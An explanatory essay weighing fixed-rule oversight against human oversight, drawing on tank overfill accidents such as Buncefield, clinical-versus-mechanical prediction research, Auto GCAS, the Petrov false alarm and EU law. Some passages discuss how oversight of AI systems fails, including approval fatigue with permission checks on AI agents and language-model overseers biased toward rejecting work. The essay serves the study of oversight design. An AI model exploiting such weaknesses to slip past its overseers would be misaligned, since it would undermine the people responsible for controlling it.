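# Fixed-rule oversight and human oversight: which is safer, and what each choice risks

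## What an overseer does and how it can fail

Processes that can do serious harm usually have an overseer, a person or system that watches the process and can stop, block or correct it. Some overseers are people, and others are fixed rules, which are decision procedures written in advance that always give the same verdict for the same inputs. Chemical plants have had to choose between people and rules for decades, and companies that deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) now face a similar choice.

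Filling a chemical tank is a simple example of oversight. The flow has to stop at some height. Either an alarm sounds and an operator closes the valve, or a level switch closes it automatically at a set height. Engineers call the automatic version a trip.

The right height for the switch or alarm depends on how long the response takes. A worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance for fuel depots, uses a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The example allows two minutes between the switch's activation and a complete stop. In that time, 40 cubic metres flow in and the level rises by 8 centimetres, so the switch is set at 19.92 metres, or a little lower to allow for surges. An operator needs longer to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out, and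 the valve may be a long way from the control room. If the response took twenty minutes, the level would rise by 80 centimetres and the alarm would have to sound at 19.2 metres. According to the guidance, operators may also hesitate if they could later be criticised for a shutdown.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, and points out that a person who intervenes must be able to see that action is necessary and have the means to take it. The means can be missing without the overseer knowing. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The control-room screens showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever fitted it into the system, and some of the supervisors did not know that, according to *Buncefield*, the report on the causes by the regulators,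 the COMAH Competent Authority.

### Misses, false alarms, bias and noise

A miss occurs when the overseer lets a dangerous case through, and the tank overflows. A false alarm occurs when the overseer stops a harmless case, so the valve closes on a tank with room to spare and a delivery runs late. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, attributes these errors to two properties of the overseer. Sensitivity is how well it tells dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of danger it requires before stopping the process. Changing the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better sensitivity can reduce both at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both measures to language models that check recommendations.

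Where the criterion should lie depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability of danger, given everything the overseer can see. Letting the process run has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

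If an overflow is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should close the valve whenever the probability of an overflow is above one in a thousand. Nearly all the stops at that threshold could be false alarms even if the operator is doing the job well.

The harm done by a false alarm is hard to estimate. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that needless braking by a driverless train may only cause a delay. But it also cites several studies in which false alarms damaged people's performance and their trust in the automation more than misses did. The paper suggests that this may not hold where the detection task is easy and people can see every mistake.

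Misses and false alarms describe single verdicts. Bias and noise describe a whole set of them. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, in one direction. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, across people or occasions. Suppose that the flow ought to stop when the tank is 90% full, and that four operators, faced with an identical filling, would stop it at 84, 88, 92 and 96%. Their average is exactly 90, so as a group they have no bias, but they are noisy. A switch at 99% stops the flow at 99% every time. It has no noise at all and a bias of nine percentage points. (Whether the operators' spread is itself dangerous is a matter of arithmetic that belongs to "When variation in an overseer raises risk".)

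*People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a real case much like the switch in that example. A safety review at a plant found a tank's highest alarm at 99% of the tank's height, and maintenance staff then found the same on several other tanks. A tank could have overflowed before anyone had time to act on the warning. None had overflowed, because the person who ordered the solvents watched the levels and bought only enough to fill each tank to 85%. A rule can also act too late because the equipment that carries it out takes time to respond. The same institute's centre for process safety (CCPS, 2008) reported that a small feed tank overflowed even though its high-level switch had tripped, because the control system could not close the valves and stop the pump in time.

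Buncefield had something closer to noise. Its gauge had several alarm levels, and each of the eight supervisors used them "in their own way", according to the COMAH Competent Authority. Sometimes they let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm, and less often past the "high-high" one. The written procedures gave no guidance on when, if ever, this was acceptable. Strictly, only the differences that would have remained on identical nights count as noise. Some of the variation arose because the depot was short of storage space and some nights were harder than others.

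### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who prefer fixed rules often give predictability as the reason. The word covers at least three properties, and an overseer can have one without the others:

- repeatability: the same input always gives the same verdict;
- a known error rate: someone has good grounds for saying how often the overseer fails in the long run;
- foreseeability: a person who knows the case can say beforehand what the verdict will be.

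A level switch can have all three. It closes the valve at the same height each time, anyone who has read the drawings knows that height, and regular tests show how often such switches fail. But under the fuel-depot guidance, automatic protection that does not meet the engineering standard for safety systems is credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, the same limit as for an ordinary alarm with an operator. The tank at Buncefield had an independent switch that should have shut off the flow. After a periodic test, the switch's check lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Nobody had fitted one, so the switch was inoperable on the night, and anyone at the depot would have wrongly predicted that it would stop the flow.

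A trained classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into allow or block. It does not tire, but nobody wrote out its criteria in full. Developers can measure its error rate by running it on thousands of cases with known answers, at least for cases like those in the test. Its verdicts may still be neither repeatable nor predictable. A language model used as a classifier often generates its output partly at random, so a second run on the same input can give a different verdict. Predicting the verdict is even harder. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that a more detailed account of how a piece of work was done gives a language-model overseer more claims to verify, which pushes it towards rejecting even correct work, so knowing that the answer is right is not enough to predict the verdict.

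A large staff may also have a known error rate but neither of the other properties. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. These are planning figures, not counts of any particular crew's errors, but they show how engineers include a person in a safety calculation alongside a valve. Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, explained in *Nuclear Engineering International* that managers who deal with large numbers of people should expect them to forget a few things and take a few short cuts, about as often as people have in the past. Managers can't use such a rate to predict what a particular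 operator will do on a given night. A known rate can also be too high, as one failure in ten would be for a tank with no other protection.

### Five ways to place authority

A person alone can oversee the tank. International Fire Fighter's *Overfilling tanks disasters and prevention* describes a fuel terminal in Puerto Rico that was filling its tanks from a ship in 2009. Operators read mechanical gauges once an hour and worked out by hand when each tank would be full. The tanks had no high-level alarm and no automatic shut-off. At 11 p.m. the supervisor calculated that one tank would be full at 1 a.m., but at midnight an operator on his rounds found a cloud of petrol vapour. About 200,000 US gallons had escaped, and the explosion and fire destroyed 17 tanks.

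Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider a rule alone, with no human supervision, sufficient where designers can formalise every relevant scenario beforehand. Their example is the low-level automation of fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for any person to supervise. Tanks can end up under a rule alone by accident. An old safety newsletter, republished by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChEmE), describes operators who had an automatic trip as a backup but came to rely on it to stop every transfer while they did something else. After a year or so the trip broke and the tank overflowed. The newsletter's author acknowledged that operators do overfill tanks, but less often than once in 18 months, so the trip had made the plant less safe.

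When a rule advises a person, the rule triggers the alarm and the person decides what to do. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve as a single safety function, which fails if any one of them does. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with a warning system should be more willing to conclude that there is danger after an alert and less willing without one, by an amount that depends on how often the system is right. People can rely on the system too much through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), says that a decision becomes in effect automated if the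 person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research results as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught the automation's errors.

A rule can also overrule a person. An interlock, in HSE's definition, prevents an operator from taking a control action that might start a hazard, however sure the operator is. An override occurs when a person decides to act against what a rule indicates, or when a rule acts against what a person does, and a site can unintentionally change which of the two prevails. In another case from International Fire Fighter, a faulty level reading shut a tank's inlet valve during a delivery. The operators saw that the tank had room, switched the valve to manual and finished the filling safely, but nobody switched it back. At the next filling, the high-level alarm sounded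 and the valve stayed open. The control-room operator at first did nothing, believing that the valve would close by itself, and about 2,000 litres of solvent spilled.

In the last arrangement, a person reviews what a rule flags. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, where people are not continuously involved but can step in when they receive an alert. The reviewer can correct the rule's false alarms but never sees the cases it misses. A high volume of flags can also cause approval fatigue, in which a person scrutinizes requests for permission less as they answer many similar ones. This is a particular worry with permission checks on AI agents.

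An advised operator can still look at the tank, unlike one who reviews only flagged cases, but this difference can disappear if the operator waits for alarms. The supervisors at Buncefield relied on the alarms, although they could have watched a gauge display. When the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., the displayed level stopped rising, no alarm sounded, and the tank overflowed about two and a half hours later.

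Any arrangement with more than one safeguard is open to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. International Fire Fighter reports that during a safety review of one tank, a process engineer described the alarm and the automatic shutdown as independent. A site inspection found that both took their reading from the same level gauge.

### Where the positions part

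Supporters of fixed rules argue that a rule people can inspect and test in advance is safer than an overseer whose judgement varies with training, health and time of day. Supporters of human oversight argue that a person may recognise dangerous cases that no rule-writer foresaw. Supporters of divided authority argue that rules and people fail on different cases, so each can catch some of the other's errors if the two are independent enough.

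Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much human overseers vary, and whether variation between verdicts raises risk by itself or only when it pushes some verdicts past a dangerous limit. It is also about how often rules fail, and whether they fail on one case at a time or on every case of a kind. The argument for letting people overrule a rule depends on whether their overrides remove more errors than they add. Most of the long experience with fixed rules comes from physical equipment, where a level is either above the switch point or below it. An AI agent's next action may have no such measurable limit, so it is an open question how much of that experience applies to AI agents.

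## The case for fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules hold that an overseer's verdict should depend on the case and not on who happens to be on shift. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People differ from one another in judgement, and the same person judges differently from one day to the next. This is an empirical claim, and "How much human overseers vary" gives the measurements.
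2. A fixed rule does not vary in this way. This is true by definition, although the sensor that feeds the rule or the valve that carries it out can still fail.
3. Engineers can test a rule before anyone relies on it, auditors can check its verdicts afterwards, and a single correction can repair it at every site. This is empirical too, since a test may leave out the cases that matter and a site may not install the correction.
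4. Engineers can therefore put an upper limit on the risk that a rule leaves, and they cannot do the same for a person.

The argument that fixed rules are safer depends mainly on testing. Consistency alone is not enough, since a level switch set too high acts too late every time. But a rule that gives the wrong result on a test case will give the same wrong result in use, so whoever finds the error can remove it for good. An operator who answers every alarm correctly during an assessment may still miss one at 3 a.m. For the argument to hold, the limit on the rule's risk must be low as well as known.

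### Formulas against experts

The largest body of evidence comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two methods of making predictions about a person from the same facts, such as test scores and life history. In the "clinical" method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement. In the "mechanical" method, someone applies a fixed rule, such as an equation, a table or a cut-off. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the mechanical method did as well or better in all of them, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

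One of the oldest known comparisons of a fixed rule with expert judgment dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided. An overseer most needs to be right about dangerous cases, which correspond here to failures on parole, and the psychiatrists were weakest at predicting those.

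William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violation. In most of them the expert had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the expert. The full analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the researchers ran the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. Getting 60% of predictions right rather than 50% was enough to count as substantially better.

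In an earlier count of the same studies, formulas did better in 64, experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 64. Those figures are at the end of the ranges most favourable to formulas. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Experience and professional training also made little difference to how experts fared against the formula. This matters for oversight because better training is the usual remedy when human overseers make mistakes.

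*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of job applicants and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, the correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, many of whom knew the job and the organisation well. For university grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts.

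The advantage did not hold for every outcome. A formula fitted to one group of applicants tends to do worse on the next, because some of the patterns it captures are coincidences in the first group's data. When the researchers applied their strictest correction for this, formulas still predicted job performance better than experts did, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.28, but the lead disappeared for career advancement and for academic results other than grades. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained, so a formula can predict better than experts and still often be wrong.

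### Why a formula can beat the people who supply its inputs

Some of the formulas in these studies relied on experts for their inputs. In 1941 the psychologist Phyllis Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It added up 30 weighted ratings from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, some highly interpretive. Wittman chose the weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 85% and the psychiatric staff for 49%. Both methods relied on people's observations of the patients but differed in how they turned those observations into a prediction.

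Psychologists can separate the reasons with a framework called the lens model. They first fit a formula to an expert's past judgements, so that it weighs each fact as the expert does on average. They then compare this copy with the expert, and with the best formula for predicting the outcome. Three correlations matter:

- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the real outcomes.
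- *G* is the correlation between the copy's predictions and the best formula's.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the expert's actual judgements and the copy's, and measures how consistently the expert applies the usual weights.

If the expert's departures from those weights contain no extra insight, then

accuracy of the expert = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

accuracy of the copy = *G* × *R*ₑ.

If *R*ₑ is 0.6, *G* is 0.9 and *R*ₛ is 0.8, the best formula has an accuracy of 0.60, the copy modelled on the expert 0.54 and the expert 0.43. The expert loses a little accuracy by weighing the facts imperfectly and more by weighing them differently from case to case. The copy is more accurate than the expert because it applies the same imperfect weights every time.

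The assumption about insight needs evidence, because an expert whose departures were well informed could beat the copy. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research found such departures typically contain little or no insight. Experts do sometimes know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as that a regular filmgoer has broken a leg and will stay home. The section "The case for a human overseer" discusses this objection.

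These results support the premise that inconsistency costs accuracy. They give less support to replacing a human overseer, because the studies tested prediction from recorded data. Somebody had already decided which facts to record, and the outcomes were common enough for researchers to count how often each method was right. An overseer watches for rare hazards and may have to notice something that nobody thought to record, as the operator in Puerto Rico did when he came across a cloud of petrol vapour on his rounds. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it.

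Designers can set a formula's weights without data on past accidents, using published research or the pooled opinion of several experts. Kuncel and colleagues note that such formulas usually remain accurate when the weights are somewhat off. But no choice of weights can make up for leaving out a fact needed to recognize the danger.

### How engineers put a number on a rule

Process engineers have gone furthest in calculating an upper limit on a rule's risk. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as valves, which together bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. The level switch that closes a tank's inlet valve can be part of one. Engineers rate each function of the system by its average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it does not work when the process needs it. The international standard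 for the process industries, IEC 61511, divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that seldom has to act, the levels are:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
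| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability that the protection fails when needed. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, protection that fails one time in a hundred cuts that to about once in a thousand years.

The probability depends on how often the equipment breaks without anyone noticing and how soon a test reveals the fault. For a simple system with a constant failure rate, a fault goes undetected for half the interval between tests on average, so

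probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

Suppose a sensor, logic unit and valve together average one hidden failure in a hundred years, and staff test them once a year. The average probability that the system will fail when it is needed is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which falls in safety integrity level (SIL) 2. A manager could halve that probability by scheduling tests every six months, which is the kind of control over risk that supporters of rules have in mind.

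If the same equipment instead sounds an alarm and an operator has to close the valve, the protection works only if both the equipment and the operator do. With HSE's typical assumption that an operator fails one time in ten, the combined probability of failure is a little over 0.1, and the factor drops from 200 to about 9.6. With HSE's more optimistic figure of one in a hundred, the factor is about 67.

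This arithmetic explains the tenfold limit that British guidance sets on the risk reduction claimed for an alarm with an operator. To claim even that much against a major accident, a site must manage the alarm more strictly than general ones, with extra documentation, training, testing and maintenance. If the site claims more, HSE treats the alarm, the operator and the valve as a safety instrumented system, and the British edition of IEC 61511 applies to all of it. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, requires such an alarm to meet at least SIL 1, with an average probability of failure below 0.1, including the operator's action. An operator who fails one time in ten reaches that limit even if the equipment never fails.

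The same limit applies to substandard automatic protection, so it favours evidence of reliability rather than machines as such. That evidence is harder to produce for a person. HSE leaves operator reliability out of its guidance on these alarms, saying that the methods for assessing it need experts to apply them and are open to user error.

The calculated limit for equipment assumes that a tested switch is working when the testers leave, but the switch at Buncefield was not. The figure therefore estimates the equipment's failures under stated conditions, and it may leave out design or maintenance mistakes that affect several parts at once.

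### A rule that flies the aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows a fixed rule to take over when a pilot can no longer act. It guards against accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent and the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

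A human overseer was watching during one of Auto GCAS's best-known rescues. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and whose F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, saw the danger at once and kept radioing the student to recover, but could not intervene in any other way. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

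An earlier device, the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, would have returned the aircraft to a safe position if the pilot had pressed a button. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* explains that this helps only pilots who realise they are disoriented. Judgement not only varies between people but can also fail in a way that prevents a person from noticing the failure. A rule based on altitude and terrain does not depend on the pilot's state.

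The designers set three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger or exceed the limits of either.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without the system stepping in.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because false alarms are unusually harmful. A needless climb could endanger a pilot who is flying low on purpose or close to another aircraft. The designers therefore made the system wait until the last moment, when hardly any pilot in control would still be flying toward the ground on purpose. At that point the evidence of danger is strong and one manoeuvre is nearly always right, which is true of few other hazards.

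In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If its true failure rate had been above one in 550, the chance of that many successes in a row would have been less than 5%. This is the kind of upper limit on failure that fixed rules are supposed to make possible, but it holds only for situations like those in the tests.

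In the latest count of saves, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That count covers only F-16s. The Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them, according to EurAsian Times. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning, and the disoriented pilot pulled up without further help. A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but the laboratory helped develop it.

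Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the system needs no action from the pilot but includes a pilot override, which an unconscious pilot cannot use. The record of Auto GCAS is therefore strong evidence for a rule that acts when the person does not, but it does not show whether a rule should prevail over a person who is awake and disagrees.

### Novel situations

Santoro (2026) argues in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that rules set in advance matter most in novel and ambiguous situations, because intuition is most likely to falter there. He asks why a single operator under extreme time pressure would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive operational data to handle. His argument challenges the usual objection to fixed rules, which is that they work for familiar dangers but people are needed for unfamiliar ones.

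Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers must rely on cues such as the van's movements, timing and distance from known threats. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition that stress and fatigue may have shaped. Either way, he thinks commanders should decide beforehand how many missed threats they will accept to spare civilians, because individual operators under pressure will not make that tradeoff consistently.

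Annett and Giordano (2026) also object, in *Synthesized Command & Control*, that algorithms may already have made many of the decisions leading up to a strike by the time an AI system asks a person to approve it.

Santoro gives arguments and no measurements, and his central question shows at most that a person may do as badly as the model in a new situation. He also assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, but a soldier close enough to see who is getting out of the van has more. A model trained on operational data is not a fixed rule that anyone can read through and check, so it lacks one of the advantages claimed for rules. A rule-writer can provide a safe default for unfamiliar situations, such as holding fire, but it is useful only if waiting is safe and the system can tell that the situation is unfamiliar.

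Santoro would also keep people on the battlefield. He wants operators to stop second-guessing individual decisions and watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as engagements drifting away from the expected pattern. The designers will not have foreseen some of those failures, so his proposal still relies on human judgement in novel situations.

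## The case for a human overseer

Even Santoro, who wants rules to settle hard decisions in advance, would keep people to notice failures that the designers did not foresee. Supporters of human oversight start from that need, and also argue that only a person can answer for a decision and that people who hand over a job gradually lose the ability to take it back. Those two further arguments could hold even if people proved poor at spotting unforeseen failures.

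### The broken leg

Paul Meehl did much to establish that formulas predict better than experts, but he also supplied the best-known objection to relying on them. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been in the past. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula may not have included any, but anyone can see that a man who has just broken his leg is unlikely to go to the cinema.

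Human experts can predict better than a formula when they have information that the formula lacks. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) compared earlier studies by what information the experts and formulas had. When both had the same information, the formulas always did better. In the few studies where experts did better, mostly in medicine, they had extra information. In one, a hospital specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness. This advantage may not last, since a later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which intensive-care patients would live to leave hospital.

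Extra information doesn't guarantee that a human will judge better than a fixed rule. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers met prisoners who were due for parole, read the reports on them and rated their prospects. None of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with how the parolees fared over the next year. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is weak but better.

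People can also see exceptions that aren't there. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included any below it who seemed to him to have a strength that the scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test compared the cut-off only with the committee's own opinions, so it does not show how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

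The broken-leg argument therefore depends on people being able to tell real exceptions from imagined ones, which gets harder as real exceptions get rarer. Suppose that a rule is right in all but one case in a thousand, and that an overseer recognises 90% of the real exceptions but also sees an exception in 1% of ordinary cases. In 100,000 cases, the overseer makes 90 correct overrides and 999 mistaken ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the plant would be safer without the overseer. The overseer is worth having only if missing a real exception is more than about eleven times as bad as a mistaken override. This may well be true when a missed exception could cause an explosion, but it isn't true of most decisions about parole or university places.

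Dawes and colleagues report that, in the few settings tested, people who could adjust a formula's answer did worse than the formula alone. The section "Whether people who can overrule a rule improve on it" covers such tests.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The most famous example of a person who recognised a real exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding the centre that operated the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when an algorithm analysing the satellite data signalled that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it had signalled five launches.

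Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what happened next. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre above his that he judged the alarm false.

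Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. A surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system had been in service for less than a year, and false alarms were known to happen. In *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview republished by the Los Angeles Times, he added that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. He was still only "50/50" on whether the alarm was false. According to Podvig's account and Petrov's own interview, he told his superiors about the alarm, although some retellings, such as *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), say he kept it from them.

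Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer a probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, and high clouds above the base may have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The satellite's designers had chosen to view the missile fields at a grazing angle to keep sunlight out of the sensors, but near the equinox that angle made the reflections much stronger. This was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, a rare condition that the designers had not allowed for. Petrov didn't know about the clouds either, but he could see that the attack on his screen made little sense.

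Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. According to a post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, not as soon as its sensors detected an attack, as the popular story has it. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general whom the Associated Press quoted alongside Petrov, also said that the leaders would have waited, though for confirmation from radar rather than for a nuclear explosion.

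Podvig has become less alarmed about the incident. An article he co-wrote in 2000 called it "all but disastrous", but his 2025 paper concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated" and that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. He still thinks that Petrov made the right call and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

A single success like this shows that a person can reject a false alarm by using knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but it is almost no evidence of how often people do so. An officer who got such calls right only one time in twenty could still have got this one right. The case is also not a random sample, since people remember it because it ended well. According to Sweeney, Petrov was convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, and said that his superiors "were lucky it was me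 on shift that night". If he was right, the verdict depended on who was on duty, which is what supporters of fixed rules object to.

Podvig also describes a less famous incident from the mid-1970s, when a technical malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it. This is better evidence of what people usually do because many people faced the same case, although the centres may have conferred, so their responses can't be counted as thirty independent tests.

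These incidents show only how operators handled false alarms. Podvig writes that Soviet operators distrusted their warning systems and tended to treat ambiguous signals as malfunctions. An operator with that habit would reject nearly every false alarm but might also dismiss a real attack. No attack came, so nobody knows how often they would have missed one. Their record may therefore reflect a reluctance to believe any alarm rather than an ability to tell real attacks from false alarms.

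People can also cause false alarms that others have to catch. In January 1978, a Soviet commander showing a radar station to a senior party official ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff and every command centre below it received a warning of a missile attack from China. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

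Supporters of fixed rules can reasonably reply that designers can learn from the Petrov case. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using an additional satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections. Designers could also have turned much of Petrov's reasoning into a rule, for example by requiring radar confirmation for any attack of only a few missiles, but they would have had to think of it beforehand. The reply is much stronger for hazards that recur and do little harm the first time than for those where the first failure could be a catastrophe.

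### Someone who can answer for the decision

A bank customer can ask a loan officer why she refused a loan, and her manager can judge her reasons and discipline her if they are bad, but nobody can question or discipline a level switch. Many people also believe that officials should consider the circumstances of each case, and a rule covers only the circumstances its writers provided for. Green (2022) describes an old dilemma in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*: judges, police officers and social workers must follow rules to treat everyone alike, but must also use discretion to respond to individuals.

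This argument can hold even if people make somewhat more mistakes than fixed rules, because a society could accept those errors in return for decisions that someone has to justify. However, an overseer's justification may not be a full record of how they reached the decision. Petrov, for example, told The Washington Post about a funny feeling in his gut and the small number of missiles, and told the Associated Press about the lack of radar confirmation.

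Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

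Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. If the employee approves results without meaningful review, the EU's data protection supervisor treats the decisions as effectively automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use, so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes what overseers must be able to do: watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in the system or override it.

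As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by amending the AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry group.

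Green objects that lawmakers have required human oversight without checking whether people can do it. He surveyed 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms, more than half of them laws or proposed laws. The documents appealed to rights and dignity but seldom cited research on how people work with algorithms. Those that did usually raised doubts, particularly about people relying too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies require.

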